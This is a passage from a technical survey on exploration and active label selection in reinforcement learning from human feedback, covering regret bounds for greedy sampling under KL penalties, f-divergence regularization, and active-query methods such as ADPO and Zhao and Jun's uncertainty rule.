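The gains were largest on the two harder tests, as one would expect if the bonus helps the model find answers it rarely gives. The comparison did not include XPO or VPO, so it does not show whether the new bonuses improve on the old ones in such cases.

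### When the policy explores without a bonus

The KL penalty may make a bonus unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that adds no bonus or penalty for uncertainty to its estimates. In each round, the learner draws one answer from its current policy and one from the reference model, gets a label, refits its reward model and adopts the policy that is best under the new estimates.

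An ordinary bandit learner may stop trying a good arm after one unlucky result. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under any reward model gives every answer at least e^(−1/β) times as often as the reference model does. With a penalty weight of β = 1, that minimum is about 37 percent as often.

This learner's regret grows only as ln T over T rounds, compared with √T in the worst case for an ordinary bandit. Wu and colleagues measure regret on the objective that includes the KL penalty. This objective is smooth around its maximum, so a small error in the estimated rewards reduces it by roughly the square of that error. The error shrinks as 1/√t, so the loss in round t is of order 1/t, and these losses add up to about ln T. In an ordinary bandit, the loss can be proportional to the error. Offline, the same effect reduces the number of comparisons the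 learner needs from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss.

These bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. Online, it is e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. For a million rounds, ln T is 14 and √T is 1,000, so with β = 0.1 the logarithmic bound is larger than the √T bound, ignoring other factors. It becomes smaller only after several hundred billion rounds. Offline, the same change in β raises the corresponding constant from about 120 to about 80 billion.

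The constant is so large that the result does not conflict with the four-answer example, where β was 0.1 and the learner had only 100 comparisons. The two analyses also measure performance differently. Huang and colleagues use the true reward alone, while Wu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from it, so a policy can do well on Wu and colleagues' measure partly by staying close to the reference model.

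XPO's designers had already found that a learner without a bonus can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β. The two results suggest that greedy sampling is enough when the penalty is strong, and that a bonus matters more when the penalty is weak. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations with six possible answers per prompt and β = 1, which favors greedy sampling. Greedy sampling learned at a similar rate to the optimistic methods but had slightly higher regret.

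Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the theory to a family of penalties that includes the KL penalty and χPO's combination. Their first algorithm adds an explicit bonus and has regret of order ln T. They do not prove that greedy sampling is efficient for the whole family.

Their second algorithm needs no estimate of uncertainty. It favors answers whose probability would change most if their estimated reward changed a little. With the KL penalty, these are the answers the current policy gives most often, so on some prompts the algorithm draws both answers from that policy. On at least half of the prompts, on average, it instead draws one answer from a version of the policy tilted toward high scores and the other from a version tilted toward low scores. This protects it against badly wrong early estimates. In the limit of long runs, the final policy's loss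 shrinks as 1/T.

In simulations with ten possible answers, the second algorithm did best, and greedy sampling was competitive. χPO's combined penalty led to smaller losses than the KL penalty. But the theory measures each loss against the best policy under its own penalty, so a smaller loss does not necessarily mean people would prefer the answers.

### Which answers to generate and which pairs to label

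An exploration bonus affects which answers the model generates, but a developer must also decide which answers people should compare. Generating an answer takes computing time, while labeling a pair takes a person's attention, and in fields such as medicine that person may need to be an expert. If the reward model already predicts with confidence which answer a person would choose, the pair may not be worth labeling even if it was worth generating.

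Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, make the two decisions separately. Their theoretical algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer, with unknown weights. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. Pick a baseline answer at random.
2. Estimate how much better each possible answer is than the baseline, and add a bonus for uncertainty. Choose the answer with the highest total.
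3. If the uncertainty about this pair is below a threshold Γ, use the chosen answer without asking anyone, and leave the policy unchanged.
4. Otherwise, replace the chosen answer with one drawn from the current policy, ask a person to compare it with the baseline, and update the estimates and the policy.

The number of labels is at most of order d²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, however many prompts arrive. Δ is the smallest nonzero gap in reward, across all prompts, between the best answer to a prompt and any other answer. With ten features (d = 10) and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 10,000 labels, ignoring constants. If one prompt has a second-best answer only 0.01 below the best, the bound rises to a million.

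As in the proof for UCB, the chosen answer falls short of the best by at most twice its width, which is the uncertainty in step 3 times a multiplier of order √d. If the threshold Γ is of order Δ/√d, this shortfall is less than Δ whenever the algorithm does not ask. The chosen answer must then be the best one, because any other answer falls short by at least Δ. Each question reduces the uncertainty by a minimum amount, which limits the number of questions to about d/Γ², or d²/Δ². To set the threshold, the designer therefore has to know Δ or try several values.

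For real language models, Ji and colleagues use a simpler rule called ADPO, which works on a fixed collection of answer pairs and decides only which ones to label. It asks a person if the model's own estimates of the two rewards differ by less than 1.5, which means that the predicted chance of either choice is below 82 percent. Otherwise it trains on the model's prediction as if a person had made that choice. They tested it on a collection of 62,000 pairs and averaged the scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

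| Method | Human labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without predicted labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

ADPO scored slightly higher than DPO while using about half as many labels. The predicted labels seem to account for this, because without them ADPO did no better than DPO stopped early. However, ADPO did worse than DPO on three of the six benchmarks, including school mathematics.

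The practical rule also doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, which the theoretical algorithm measures by how well earlier comparisons cover the features of the pair. A small difference in estimated reward may mean that the model has learned little about the pair, or that it has learned that the answers are about equally good. In the second case the uncertainty is aleatoric, and another label adds little information.

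Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also choose labels from a fixed collection, but they combine the two measures. Their goal is to predict correctly which answer people prefer in every pair, so they need to know only whether the difference in reward is positive or negative. Many earlier methods label the pair with the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun instead label the pair whose interval would have to move farthest to exclude zero:

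remaining uncertainty = width − |estimated difference|.

Suppose the interval for one pair of answers runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and the interval for another runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the preferred answer is already clear. Its remaining uncertainty, the half-width minus the midpoint, is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The second interval includes zero, and its remaining uncertainty is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so a person should label the second pair.

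They show how much this can reduce the number of labels, using an example of d unrelated pairs where one pair has a small difference ε and the others have a difference of 1. Their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, while labeling the pair with the widest interval needs on the order of d/ε², because it keeps labeling pairs that are already clear. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these are 200 and 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

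For collections in general, Zhao and Jun have a second, more complicated algorithm, which plans its labels in batches. The main term in its bound is

ρ* = min over allocations of max over pairs of (variance of the estimated difference)/(true difference)².

An allocation divides the labels among the pairs, and the variance is what remains under that allocation. Easy collections have a small ρ*, so this bound depends on the particular problem, not just the worst case. Zhao and Jun prove that no reliable method can need far fewer labels than this main term. The gap is a factor of about 1.2 if no reward difference exceeds 2, and about 19 if differences can reach 5. But the full bound has further terms and logarithmic factors. The algorithm also collects a second label for every pair it chose in its main phase, because the confidence intervals for the final reward model assume that earlier answers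 did not influence the choice of pairs.

Ji and colleagues' rule and Zhao and Jun's rule both direct human effort toward close calls. In the example with 100 pairs, half of the 200 labels go to the one pair whose answers differ by only 0.1. Judged by value of information, this may be a poor use of people's time, since a policy that gives the worse of two nearly equal answers loses little reward. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the answers correctly, not just identify the best one. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.
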